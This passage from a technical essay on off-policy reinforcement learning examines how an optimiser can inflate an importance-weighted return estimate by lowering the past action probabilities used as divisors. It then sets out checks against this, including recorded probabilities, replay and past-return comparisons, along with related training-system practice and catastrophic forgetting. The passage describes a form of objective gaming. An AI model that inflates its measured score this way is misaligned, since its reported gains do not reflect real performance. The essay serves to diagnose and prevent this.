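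But the program still divides by the current $p$, so the estimate changes whenever an update to the shared parameters changes $p$. If $p$ drifts to 0.1, the false gain of case C appears despite the block, and the slope with respect to $q$ is 5 instead of 1. With a single rewarded action this only makes the updates too large, but with several it can make training settle on the wrong policy.

The headline example from the start shows how. The log holds 20 showings of A, which pays 1, and 80 of B, which pays 0.5. Suppose that the website has one policy for all dates and recomputes its past probabilities at each step, with the gradient blocked. Every weight is then exactly 1, because the numerator and divisor are equal, and the estimate stays at 0.6 throughout. The computed gradient is

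$$0.2\,\nabla\log\pi(A) \;+\; 0.4\,\nabla\log\pi(B).$$

Following this gradient leads to a policy that shows A a third of the time and earns about 0.67. With recorded probabilities, the gradient would lead to a policy that always shows A and earns 1. The blocked version favours B because the old policy showed B so often, and importance weights should correct that imbalance.

A stop-gradient gives the right update if the current parameters are the ones that produced the data, as they are for the first gradient step after a model collects a fresh batch. POLIS takes 100 steps on a log that can contain draws from many versions of $\rho$, so a stop-gradient alone wouldn't be enough. A program can also compute the probabilities once, before the first step, and reuse them for the rest of training. This is equivalent to recording them when the model acted, provided that the model hasn't been updated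 since.

Blocking the gradient also doesn't affect choices made without it. If an engineer trains twenty versions with different settings and keeps the one with the highest estimate, that choice favours versions whose past probabilities happened to fall.

The published POLIS objective does not include the block. Without it, the optimiser can obtain the false gain if the program reuses the agent's original draws. An inspector therefore has to check whether the program makes fresh replays before every gradient step and whether its gradient includes the sampling term.

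### A behaviour model fitted to the log

If nobody recorded the probabilities and the old policies are gone, a new model fitted to the logged actions can supply the divisor in the importance weights. Hanna and colleagues do this with maximum likelihood, choosing the model that makes the logged actions most probable. This fit ignores the rewards, so the optimiser cannot inflate the estimate by lowering the past probabilities, as long as the fitted model stays fixed while the policy trains.

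They prove that the resulting estimate is biased, but that it approaches the true return as the log grows if the family of models they fit includes the real behaviour policy. Its variance in large logs is then no higher than with the true probabilities. They fit the model to the same log they use for the estimate, because a model fitted to a separate log can't correct for chance imbalances in this one.

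A model that is too flexible can overfit the log, and Hanna and colleagues warn that this can give the estimate a high variance. Overfitting can also badly bias the estimate. Suppose that each visitor to the website is different and a large network memorises which headline each one saw, so that it gives every logged action a probability close to 1. The estimate for the policy that shows A 60 percent of the time is then about (20 × 0.6 × 1 + 80 × 0.4 × 0.5)/100 = 0.28, but the true value is 0.8. Hanna and colleagues propose using separate validation data to limit overfitting, although their experiments with neural networks suggest that the model that best fits the validation data doesn't always give the best estimate of return.

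The false gain returns if the policy objective also trains the behaviour model. Suppose that a program maximises the estimate plus $\lambda$ times the average log-likelihood of the logged actions, where $\lambda$ sets how much the fit counts. In the four-case example, this is

$$\frac{q}{2p} \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\big(\log p + \log(1-p)\big).$$

The likelihood term is highest at the true value, $p = 0.5$, so its slope there is zero. The estimate still increases as $p$ decreases, so $p$ starts to fall whatever the value of $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 3$, $q$ held at 0.5 and small steps, $p$ settles at one third, where the estimate is 0.75 and the true return is 0.5. If $q$ then rises above about 0.515, $p$ no longer has a value at which it can settle, and it falls towards zero.

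A larger $\lambda$ moves the resting point closer to 0.5 and allows it to exist at higher values of $q$. It never removes the incentive to lower $p$, because as $p$ approaches zero, $q/(2p)$ grows faster than the log-likelihood falls. The simple remedy is to fit the behaviour model by likelihood alone and then freeze it. The freeze has to include any network layers that the behaviour model shares with the policy, or policy training will still change the divisor.

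### Which divisor language-model training uses

Reinforcement learning for language models usually involves two programs, a sampler that generates text quickly and a trainer that computes the gradients. In asynchronous training, the sampler keeps generating while the trainer updates the model, so a text may come from a version several updates old. Parts of a long text may come from different versions.

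Many of these systems use proximal policy optimisation (PPO) or its variant GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt. PPO limits how far an update can move the policy from a reference policy. In the original algorithm, the reference is also the policy that produced the data. Decoupled PPO, which *QaRL* (2026) traces to a 2022 paper by Hilton and colleagues, separates the two. *Sherpa* (2026), on training language models to teach, gives the two ratios for each token:

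$$r = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}, \qquad w = \frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\mu}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the token's probability under the policy that generated it, $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ is its probability under the model just before the current update, and $\pi_\theta$ is its probability under the model being trained. PPO's clipping applies to $r$, and the trainer treats $w$ as a constant.

The product of the two ratios is $\pi_\theta/\mu$. Suppose the sampler recorded a probability of 0.5 and the trained model now gives 0.6. If $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ is 0.4, then $r$ is 1.5, $w$ is 0.8 and their product is 1.2. If $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ were 0.1, $r$ would be 6 and $w$ would be 0.2, but the product would still be 1.2. Changing the recomputed probability therefore can't inflate the full weight, because the denominator is still the recorded probability.

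A poor choice of $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ can still reduce performance, because it changes which updates PPO's limit blocks. In asynchronous systems, the version that generated a text is often gone by the time training starts, so a later one is used as the reference instead. Guan and colleagues measured the effect on a model with 30 billion parameters. On the in-store tasks of VitaBench, a test of AI agents, average success was 18.3 percent with the later version and 34.6 percent with the correct one. On telecom customer-service tasks from another benchmark, the results were nearly equal, at 44.75 and 45 percent. A moving average of recent parameters, which takes much less memory than a set of snapshots, reached 33.4 percent on the VitaBench tasks.

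Several recent systems record the sampler's probabilities and use them directly. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a report on the Xing 4 language models, specifies that each generated segment keeps its original probabilities even if the trainer later recomputes them with updated weights. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a similar cache, and its training system also discards any text more than one update old. *GLM-5* describes keeping a full history of old versions as infeasible and divides by the sampler's probabilities instead, which introduces some bias. Hu and colleagues, who also use recorded probabilities, block the gradient through the whole ratio, then multiply that ratio by the log-probability of the token under the trained model. This gives the same gradient as differentiating only the numerator, and no gradient reaches the divisor.

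In verl, an open-source training library, an inspector can tell from the settings how the trainer gets its reference probabilities. By default, it recomputes them at the start of a training epoch. With `bypass_mode` on, it uses the sampler's recorded probabilities instead. A separate setting, `rollout_is`, adds the correction for the difference between the sampler's probabilities and the recomputed ones. If both settings are off, the recomputed probabilities replace the sampler's without correction, which verl's documentation calls mathematically incorrect whenever the two differ.

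The sampler's and trainer's probabilities often differ even when both hold the same version of the model. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) attributes this to the sampler's lower-precision numbers, its different low-level code, and the adjustments it makes to the probabilities before choosing a token. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Killian (2026) found that the mismatch behaves roughly like a random shift in a token's log-odds, of about the same size whatever the token's probability. Such a shift has the largest proportional effect on improbable tokens. Raising the log-odds by 0.2 increases a probability of 0.99 by about 0.2 percent of its value, and a probability of 0.01 by 22 percent.

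These small differences can ruin training. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared an ordinary sampler with one built to match the trainer's probabilities exactly. With the matching sampler, a 1.7-billion-parameter model kept its training reward at about 0.93. With the ordinary sampler and recomputed divisors, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 within 650 steps and eventually to almost zero. With the ordinary sampler and recorded divisors, it fell to about 0.4 but didn't collapse completely.

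Recorded divisors didn't prevent the decline because the trainer still computes the numerator with its own arithmetic. An update can raise a token's probability in the trainer without raising it in the sampler, the program that generates the text. In a separate test, after updates in the first ten steps of training, 17.3 percent of token probabilities had moved opposite to the intended direction. With the matching sampler, none had. As in the POLIS failure, the objective can improve without better behaviour. But here the error comes from numerical differences between the two programs, and the optimiser can't lower the recorded divisor.

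Systems often cap the weight that corrects for these differences, which is called truncated importance sampling. The sample configuration in verl's *Rollout Correction* sets the cap at 2, and *Motif 3* keeps its weights between 0.2 and 5. The cap reduces the influence of a very wrong ratio but doesn't make the divisor more accurate. In the experiments in *Beyond Precision* (2026), truncating the weights or leaving out the affected data sometimes only delayed the collapse.

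Training can also do without past probabilities. *ASymPO* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains on old texts using only the current model's probabilities, because reliable records of past probabilities require the sampler and trainer to agree on tokens, model versions and numerical details. This removes the divisor that an optimiser could lower, but it also removes the correction for how often the older model produced each text. The method addresses a different imbalance, in which one group of answers dominates the update because the log-probabilities of good and bad answers can differ in size. It divides each answer's loss by that answer's average negative log-probability per token under the current model.

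## Checking the estimate against the reward history

Simply looking at past rewards reveals the fall in past probabilities only some of the time, although Liotet and colleagues call it "easily spotted by looking at the past reward". In case C of the four-case example, the estimate is 2.5 but no logged reward exceeds 1, so the inflation is obvious from the log. In case D, the check misses the inflation because the estimate of 0.5 equals the average logged reward, although the policy will earn only 0.1.

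A more precise version of the claim compares what the agent earned on past dates with what the current model would have earned on the same dates. The agent earned 0.5 per step. The current model would choose the good action on those dates with probability $p$, so its past return is also $p$, which is 0.1 in both case C and case D. Training that makes rewarded past actions improbable under the current model also lowers the model's past return, which the comparison detects.

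### The past-return term

To discourage the false gain, Liotet and colleagues add the return over the last $\alpha$ steps to the objective:

$$\check J(\rho) \;=\; \frac{1}{C_\omega}\sum_t \omega^{T-t}\,\gamma^{\,t-T+\alpha-1}\, r_t, \qquad C_\omega = \sum_t \omega^{T-t}.$$

Both sums run over the $\alpha$ time steps in the log. The experiments set $\gamma$ and $\omega$ to 1, which makes $\check J$ the average reward per step. The optimiser maximises $\hat J + \check J$ minus a penalty for variance.

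The hyper-policy's parameters $\rho$ appear on the left of this formula but not on the right. If the program reads the rewards $r_t$ from a frozen log, they are constants, so their average has a gradient of zero. Adding the average to the objective raises every candidate model's score by the same amount. In the example, all four cases gain 0.5, and case C still has the highest score by a wide margin.

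The history therefore constrains the model only if the program works out what the current parameters would have earned. Liotet and colleagues intend this, since their variance bound treats the past rewards as outcomes of draws from the current hyper-policy. But a programmer who copied the formula and filled in the logged rewards would get a constant term, which has no effect on the optimisation. Replay, a score-function gradient or reweighting can each make the term depend on the current parameters.

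### Replay

Replay puts the current model back into the past conditions and recalculates its rewards. It's possible in POLIS because of what the paper calls Assumption 6.1, which splits the state $x$ into a part $x^c$ that the agent can influence and a part $x^u$ that it can't:

$$P_t(x'\mid x,a) \;=\; P^c\big(x'^{\,c}\mid x^c,x^u,a\big)\; P^u_t\big(x'^{\,u}\mid x^u\big).$$

Here $P_t$ gives the probability of the next state $x'$ after action $a$. The uncontrollable part may drift over time but does not depend on the action, while the controllable part depends on the action through a fixed rule.

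In the currency task, the exchange rate is uncontrollable and the agent's current position is controllable. The reward is the new position multiplied by the next change in the rate, minus a fee for changing position. Anyone with the recorded rates can therefore calculate what different trades would have earned, if the trades are too small to move the market, as Liotet and colleagues assume. In the dam task, the inflow of water is uncontrollable and the lake level is controllable.

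For each past date, the program draws new policy parameters from the current hyper-policy, applies the resulting policy, updates the controllable part and records the reward. It has to give the hyper-policy the *old* date as input. In case C, a replay that used tomorrow's date would choose the good action with probability $q = 0.5$, earn 0.5 and fail to reveal the fault.

*Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues, 2022) studies this kind of problem in general and gives a sailing example. Route 1 takes 100 units of time in an east wind and 50 in a west wind, while route 2 takes 1 and 51. Suppose a sailor has only used route 1 but has recorded the wind on every trip, and it came from the east 49 percent of the time. From this record, the sailor can work out that route 2 would have averaged 26.5 units instead of 74.5. Importance weighting couldn't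 do this, because it needs logged trips on route 2.

The sailor must also know how long each route takes in each wind. Sinclair and colleagues assume that the reward rule and the system's response to actions are both known, so only the outside inputs are uncertain. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* that if either is unknown, we can no longer work out what another policy would have earned from a recorded series of outside inputs. Replay therefore requires a simulator for the controllable part as well as Assumption 6.1.

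Such simulators can be noticeably wrong. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026) compares one with two real deployments of stock-ordering policies at a large retailer, covering about 20,000 and 100,000 products. The simulator replayed the actual demand, prices and delivery times, and simulated the inventory. Even though it was restarted from the real state each week, its total volume of arriving stock was off by an average of 13.2 percent in one deployment and 11.8 percent in the other. For individual products, simulated sales were close to the real ones, but simulated orders matched poorly.

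These errors are in stock volume, not reward, so they don't translate directly into a margin for the past-return check. They suggest measuring the simulator's error before attributing a modest fall to the model. One way is to run the logged actions through the simulator and check whether it reproduces the logged rewards. A simulator that passes this test may still be inaccurate under the current model, because Wang and colleagues also found signs that accuracy depends on which policy chooses the actions.

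When the simulator is good, replay is the most informative of the three methods. It doesn't need recorded probabilities, and it follows the consequences of each action, such as the lower lake level after a large release of water. Repeating it also takes little compute. In case C, 100 replays of a single step give a past return of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.03, far below the 0.5 that the agent earned.

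### A score-function gradient on logged rewards

When replay is impossible, a program can still get a nonzero gradient from logged rewards. The score-function method, known as REINFORCE in its simplest form, uses only the sampling term of the general gradient rule, because a logged reward doesn't depend on $\rho$:

$$\nabla_\rho\,\mathbb{E}[r_t] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_t\,\nabla_\rho \log \nu_\rho(\theta_t\mid t)\,\big].$$

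Schulman and colleagues show how to implement it with a surrogate objective, a formula used only because it has the right gradient. Here, the surrogate is each reward multiplied by the log-probability of the draw that produced it.

The method needs the logged actions or draws, their dates and situations, and the rewards. It doesn't need a simulator or recorded probabilities. In the four-case example, the average surrogate is $\frac12\log p$, which falls from −0.35 at the start to −1.15 in cases C and D. An inspector who calculates it before and after training would notice the drop in both cases.

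But the identity holds only if the current parameters produced the draws. On a frozen log, the slope of the surrogate is $1/(2p)$, whereas the true slope of the past return is 1. The two agree at the start, but in case C the surrogate's slope is 5. This makes the update too strong when only one action is rewarded, and can make it favour the wrong action when several are. In the headline example, the score-function gradient equals the gradient with recomputed divisors and a stop-gradient, which favoured the worse headline. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) similarly warns that plain REINFORCE on data from a poor policy can end at a sub-optimal policy unless something limits the updates or reweights the samples.

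Adding a constant to every reward can also change where the surrogate is highest. If every reward in the four-case log were higher by 1, the good action would have a reward of 2 and the bad one a reward of 1. The good action would still be better by the same amount, but the surrogate would be highest at $p = 2/3$ instead of $p = 1$. On fresh draws, adding a constant doesn't change the average gradient, which is why many programs subtract a baseline, often the mean reward, to reduce noise. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) proved in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that on old data a positive baseline pushes the policy away from the logged behaviour and a negative one pulls it closer. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) describes a method that lowers the baseline to keep the policy near its data.

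Negative rewards cause the worst trouble. The surrogate for a punished action grows without limit as the action's probability approaches zero, because the logarithm of that probability goes to minus infinity. A model that learns from its own fresh actions rarely has this problem, since it soon stops producing the punished ones, but they remain in a fixed log. When Le Roux and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on school mathematics, plain REINFORCE substantially reduced its accuracy as the data became more out of date. No reward in the POLIS dam task is positive, so maximising a surrogate built from that log could only lower the density of past behaviour, moving the distribution away from the data indefinitely.

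Even with positive rewards, a high surrogate isn't evidence of a high return. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) compares training with and without importance weights. The unweighted model reproduced the high-return actions in the log better but did worse on all three estimates of its policy's return. The score-function method is therefore a reasonable warning sign and a crude way to keep past probabilities from falling, but it can't measure how far the past return has fallen.

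### Reweighting past rewards with recorded probabilities

If the system recorded the probability of each action when the agent took it, importance weighting can estimate the current model's past return in units of reward:

$$\hat J_{\text{past}} \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \frac{\nu_\rho(\theta_t\mid t)}{b_t}\; r_t,$$

where $b_t$ is the recorded density of the draw $\theta_t$ and $N$ is the number of entries. The numerator uses the current parameters with the old date. Unlike the mixture in the POLIS divisor, this needs only one recorded number per draw.

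In the four-case example, each good entry gets the weight $p/0.5$, so the estimated past return is $\frac14 \times 2 \times p/0.5 = p$.

| Case | Estimated future return | Current model's past return | Reward actually earned | Estimate plus past return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| B: honest gain | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| C: false gain | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| D: joint decline | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

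In case D, the past and future probabilities have fallen together, so every importance weight in the original estimate equals 1 (0.1/0.1 for good entries and 0.9/0.9 for bad ones). The estimate therefore matches the average logged reward, and no statistic calculated from the weights, such as their mean or spread, can distinguish case D from case A. The inspector can detect the fault only by comparing the current model's past return of 0.1 with the 0.5 that the agent earned.

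However, the check doesn't measure the future return. The past return is the same in cases C and D, although one policy will earn 0.5 and the other 0.1. Once the check shows a problem, the inspector can recalculate the original estimate with the recorded probabilities in the divisor, which gives the right answer in both cases.

The formula above also gives a gradient, which is the score-function gradient with each entry multiplied by its weight. In case C, the gradient is 5 × 0.2 = 1, which is correct.

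*Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* comes closest to using this test in practice, because its forecasts start from reweighted past returns. A serious weakness, which the paper describes, is that each past episode provides only one trajectory. If the current policy would almost never produce that trajectory, the estimated return is close to zero, whatever the policy would have earned.

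A past return near zero complicates the check, because the POLIS failure also produces one. The current model may have become worse on past dates, or it may have switched to good actions that the log hardly contains. In the four-case example, the log contains both actions, so the low value is trustworthy. If the model had moved to an unlogged third action, the weights on all the logged entries would have shrunk, and their mean would have fallen well below 1.

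With the POLIS settings, a log can have too few useful draws as soon as training starts. The standard deviation of each policy parameter is about 1.65 while the agent gathers its initial data. Liotet and colleagues then reset it to about 0.37 for the start of training and leave the rest of the hyper-policy unchanged. In the currency task, which has three parameters and a log of 500 steps, only about three of the initial draws should fall within one new standard deviation of the mean on all three parameters. A draw exactly at the mean has a weight of about 90. An estimate of past return from this log would depend on a handful of draws, so replay is much better here.

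A single weight per draw also does not account for the influence of earlier draws. In the dam task, a model that released more water in March would have faced a lower lake in April, but the logged April reward reflects the lake level produced by the old model's releases. Multiplying the ratios over the earlier steps would correct for this, but the estimate would have high variance.

### Why adding the past return is a weak deterrent

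Suppose a program estimates the current model's past return correctly and adds it to the objective, as POLIS does. The last column of the table gives the result on a frozen log. Case D now scores 0.6 against 1.0 for case A, so the term discourages the joint decline. But an optimiser would still choose the false gain in case C, which scores 2.5 + 0.1 = 2.6, over the real improvement in case B, which scores only 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4.

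The past return can fall by only 0.5 in total, while the estimate can rise without limit. At the start, a small decrease in $p$ raises the estimate by as much as it lowers the past return. As soon as $q$ rises above 0.5 or $p$ falls below 0.5, the estimate gains more than the past return loses, so $p$ keeps falling.

Multiplying the past return by a constant $\kappa$ helps, but no single value is always large enough. With $q$ at 0.5, leaving $p$ at 0.5 beats lowering it to 0.1 only if $\kappa$ is above 5, and beats lowering it to 0.01 only if $\kappa$ is above 50. A large $\kappa$ also rewards the model for raising $p$ towards 1, where the estimate falls to $q/2$, half the true return. The objective then mostly measures how well the model would have done in the past.

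The balance is even less favourable in POLIS because, with both discounts at 1, $\check J$ is an average over past steps, whereas $\hat J$ is a sum over $\beta$ future steps. Liotet and colleagues chose $\beta = 50$ for the dam and either 500 or 100 for currency trading, depending on which years they used to select the settings. With $\beta = 50$ in the four-case example, lowering $p$ from 0.5 to 0.49 adds about 0.5 to the future estimate and subtracts 0.01 from the past return.

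Lower discounts wouldn't fix this. In $\check J$, $\omega$ shrinks the older rewards and $\gamma$ shrinks the newer ones. If both were 0.99 and the log held 500 steps of constant reward, the past-return term would be only about 3 percent of that reward.

These calculations apply when the program computes $\hat J$ from the agent's original draws. With fresh replays and the full gradient, there is less inflation for the past-return term to prevent. The published experiments vary $\beta$ and the variance penalty but never remove the past return from POLIS, so they don't show how much the term contributes.

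A lower limit on the past return works better than a bonus for it. If the program rejects any update that takes the current model's past return below 0.45, then $p$ can't go below 0.45, and the estimate $q/(2p)$ can't exceed the true return by more than 11 percent. The limit relies on an accurate measure of the past return, and it would also block some useful changes, because a policy suited to future conditions may legitimately do worse in past ones.

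### What can make the check silent or misleading

The easiest way to disable the check is to use recomputed probabilities in it. If the current model supplies both the numerator and the denominator of each weight, every weight is $p/p = 1$, and the reweighted past return always equals the average logged reward. Cases C and D then look perfect. A system that never recorded its probabilities, like those Liu and colleagues designed their training method for, can't use reweighting unless it has saved the old models. Without them, it has to rely on replay or on the cruder score-function comparison.

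Noisy rewards can hide a real fall. The inspector should compare the two returns entry by entry, because subtracting each logged reward from its reweighted value removes much of their shared variation. In the four-case example, with exact rewards, a log of four entries would typically show a fall of about two standard errors. If random noise with a standard deviation of 5 were added to each reward, reaching the same confidence would take about 400 entries. Real logs usually need more entries than such a calculation suggests, because entries close together in time are often similar.

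Pairing also helps when checking replayed returns. Sinclair and colleagues recommend comparing actions under the same outside inputs, because a bad wind tends to slow a boat on either route. For the same reason, the current model's replayed return in a dry year should be compared with what the agent earned that year, not with its long-run average.

The check covers only the past, so a model can pass it and still fail later if the exchange rate starts to behave differently. Replay also becomes misleading if the agent's actions affect inputs that were assumed to be external, for instance if its orders grow large enough to move the price.

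Training on the past return also makes the check less independent. An optimiser that has spent 100 gradient steps raising the past return on a log will probably score well on that log, whether or not the future estimate is sound. Liotet and colleagues warn that choosing a system's settings by past performance can also overfit the past. With settings chosen on 2009–2012, POLIS did worse on the 2017–2020 currency data than every competing method except the stationary one. Holding back some past dates from training gives a fairer test.

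### Carrying out the check

1. Save the current parameters and choose a set of past dates, preferably ones that training didn't use. Calculate the average reward that the agent earned on them.
2. Decide whether replay is possible. The outside inputs must be on record and unaffected by the agent's actions, and the simulator must know the reward rule and how the controllable part responds.
3. If it is, run the logged actions through the simulator and compare the results with the logged rewards. The difference is a rough measure of the simulator's error.
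4. Replay the current model many times over the same inputs, giving it the original dates, and average its rewards.
5. If replay isn't possible but the system recorded its probabilities, multiply each logged reward by the current probability of the action on its original date, divided by the recorded one. For sequences, multiply the ratios up to the time of each reward. Check that the result doesn't rest on a few entries.
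6. If neither method is available, calculate the reward-weighted log-probability of the logged actions before and after training. Treat a fall as a reason to investigate, and don't read it as an amount of lost reward.
7. For replay or reweighting, subtract the reward earned from the current model's past return, date by date, and work out the standard error of the average difference.
8. If the difference is larger than two standard errors and the simulator's error can't explain it, stop using the original estimate. Recalculate it with recorded probabilities or fresh replays. This applies to a rise as well as a fall, because the original estimate can also hide a real improvement.
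9. Repeat the check after each round of training, before the agent acts on the new parameters.

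## How this resembles catastrophic forgetting and where it differs

Liotet and colleagues describe the fall in past probabilities as "akin to catastrophic forgetting", which is the loss of earlier competence as a model trains on newer data. In both cases, the current model gives little probability to actions that used to earn rewards and would do badly if the old conditions came back. But the causes differ, so some standard remedies for forgetting don't help with the POLIS failure.

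Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018) demonstrate ordinary forgetting in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*. They trained one network on three tasks in DMLab, a set of 3D game environments, in a repeating cycle. The score on each task dropped as soon as training moved to the next. On one task, the network averaged 18.0 over the whole run, compared with 32.4 when it trained on all three together. One network could therefore handle all three tasks, but training on each overwrote what it had learned on the others. Similarly, a time-dependent hyper-policy can improve next Tuesday's behaviour without losing last Tuesday's.

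### A side effect or a rewarded change

In ordinary training on a new task, the objective has no term for the old one, so old behaviour changes only because both tasks use the same parameters. When POLIS trains on a frozen log, the objective includes the probability of past behaviour, and lowering that probability for a rewarded draw raises the return estimate.

Using separate networks for the past and the future would stop ordinary forgetting, because training one network can't overwrite the other, but it would make the POLIS failure worse. In the four-case example, where the estimate is $q/(2p)$, the optimiser could then lower the past probability $p$ without affecting the future probability $q$. When the parameters are shared, an update that lowers $p$ and $q$ by the same proportion leaves the estimate unchanged, so the sharing that causes ordinary forgetting partly restrains the POLIS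 failure.

Ordinary forgetting also tends to slow down once the model has learned the new task and its gradients shrink. By contrast, the slope of the POLIS estimate with respect to $p$ gets steeper as $p$ falls, from −1 at the start to −25 in case C.

The POLIS failure also depends on the old rewards, which ordinary forgetting does not. In POLIS, the direct pressure to lower a logged draw's past probability is proportional to its reward, so it is strongest for the best draws and absent for those that earned nothing. If, among actions that started out about equally probable, past probabilities have fallen mainly for the well-rewarded ones, that is some evidence of the POLIS failure. The negative rewards in the dam task push past probabilities up instead, so the result hardly resembles forgetting, although the model's past return can still fall.

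### Why rehearsal is not enough

The usual remedy for forgetting is rehearsal, or continuing to train on old data. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows its effect on agents trained on four simulated parking tasks in turn, for 500,000 steps each. PPO, which trains on fresh data, forgot earlier tasks. Soft actor-critic, which also learns from a buffer of the last million steps, kept its performance as long as the buffer held enough samples from the old tasks.

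*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) suggests mixing a small share of old samples into each training batch, with importance weights that leave the average gradient unchanged. Training then still includes examples of the old behaviour even when the current model has almost stopped producing it.

POLIS already trains on old data at every step, and this causes the problem when the log is frozen, because each rewarded draw gives the optimiser another past probability to lower. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that the protection from rehearsal depends on what the stored experience preserves. A log of draws and rewards doesn't preserve how likely each draw was unless it also records the probabilities.

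### Where to measure the change

Recent studies of language models differ on where to look for forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. The experiments trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. As the models learned the new tasks, their performance on older ones stayed nearly unchanged with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found the same difference across several models and datasets.

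Shenfeld and colleagues could predict forgetting from the KL divergence between the original and trained models *on the new task*. This divergence explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71 percent in the language models. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning trains on the model's own outputs, which keeps the trained model close to the original. They didn't study algorithms that, like POLIS, gather new data while also learning from older data.

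Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that the divergence has to be measured on the old tasks. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on five visual reasoning tasks in sequence. With GRPO, its accuracy averaged 59.3 percent just after it learned each task, but 48.5 percent across the same tasks at the end. A KL penalty on the current task raised the final figure to 52.2 percent for this model, but the benefit wasn't consistent across model sizes. They also prove that the loss of return on an old task is at most

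$$B\,\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,D},$$

where $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ is the number of steps and $D$ is the average KL divergence per step of the new policy from the old one, measured in situations that the old policy met on the old task.

Case C shows why it matters for POLIS where the divergence is measured. Future behaviour hasn't changed, so the divergence on future dates is zero and doesn't reveal the change in past behaviour. On past dates, where the probability of the good action has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1, the divergence is 0.51. The bound then allows a loss of up to 0.51 in past return, and the actual loss is 0.4. The measure that Shenfeld and colleagues used therefore can't serve as a check here. This is consistent with the pattern they found, because their training didn't reward the models for changing old behaviour. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026)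 reports that even in ordinary fine-tuning, the divergence between outputs doesn't fully predict forgetting.

### Holding a model to its past action probabilities

Some methods store the probabilities that an earlier model gave to its actions and penalise the current model for departing from them. Rolnick and colleagues do this in CLEAR, which trains on an equal mixture of new and stored experience. For each stored step, the system keeps the network's outputs for all the actions, from which it can recover the full distribution $\mu$. It then adds the penalty

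$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi) \;=\; \sum_a \mu(a)\,\log\frac{\mu(a)}{\pi(a)},$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy. A similar penalty keeps the network's predictions of future reward close to the stored ones.

On the DMLab task where plain sequential training averaged 18.0, adding stored experience raised the average to 28.7, and also adding the two penalties that preserve the old outputs raised it to 31.4. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on old data. The penalties also helped on the other two tasks.

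CLEAR also uses $\mu$ as the divisor in its importance weights, so the optimiser can't inflate them by lowering past probabilities, and the penalty only has to deal with ordinary forgetting. If a program recomputed the divisor and relied on the penalty alone, the optimiser could still produce the false gain. On the four-case log, the penalty equals the likelihood term for a jointly trained behaviour model up to a constant, and it fails to remove the incentive for the same reason.

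The direction of the divergence also affects how large the penalty can get. *LiBOG* (Pei, Mei and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to generate optimisation algorithms for a changing series of problems. It penalises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_e)$, where $\pi_e$ is a saved copy of the best model so far on the current task. In the four-case example, with 0.5 as the saved probability, this penalty can't exceed 0.69 however far $p$ falls, whereas CLEAR's, which takes the divergence in the opposite direction, grows without limit.

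Pei and colleagues also tested whether it is better to preserve behaviour or parameters. On a normalised scale, their method scored 0.9824 with both penalties, 0.9823 with the behaviour penalty alone, and 0.9751 with the parameter penalty alone, which was worse than the 0.9781 from ordinary fine-tuning. These are averages of five runs on one order of tasks. The system discards the saved copy after each task, so the result isn't direct evidence about preserving behaviour from earlier tasks.

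Protecting parameters worked much better for Luo and colleagues. Their method limits changes to the parameters that moved most during earlier tasks, and average accuracy fell only from 69.7 percent just after learning to 67.3 percent at the end. The method doesn't need old data, but it doesn't record the true past probabilities, which POLIS needs for its divisor.

### When losing past behaviour does harm

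An agent with one unbroken run of experience never returns to an earlier time, and Liotet and colleagues acknowledge that past performance is not its direct objective. Forgetting old behaviour does no harm if the earlier conditions never return, the future policy uses separate parameters, and the system has recorded its past probabilities.

Conditions often do return. Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, give the example of music listeners, whose tastes differ between weekdays and weekends. Their method estimates a policy's value on a future date from past dates with the same features, such as the day of the week. To estimate the value for next Saturday, it might use only past Saturdays and give each entry seven times its usual weight to make up for the omitted days. A regression model accounts for remaining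 differences between the dates.

In the POLIS dam task, the log covers almost three years, but the objective covers only the next 50 days. An optimiser could gain by lowering the probability of past actions from seasons outside those 50 days, even though the agent would need that behaviour again a few months later. The harm might be brief. In an experiment on Atari games, Rolnick and colleagues found that a network without protection against forgetting forgot badly but quickly recovered its old performance when a game returned. For a dam operator, though, even a short period of relearning may be unacceptable.

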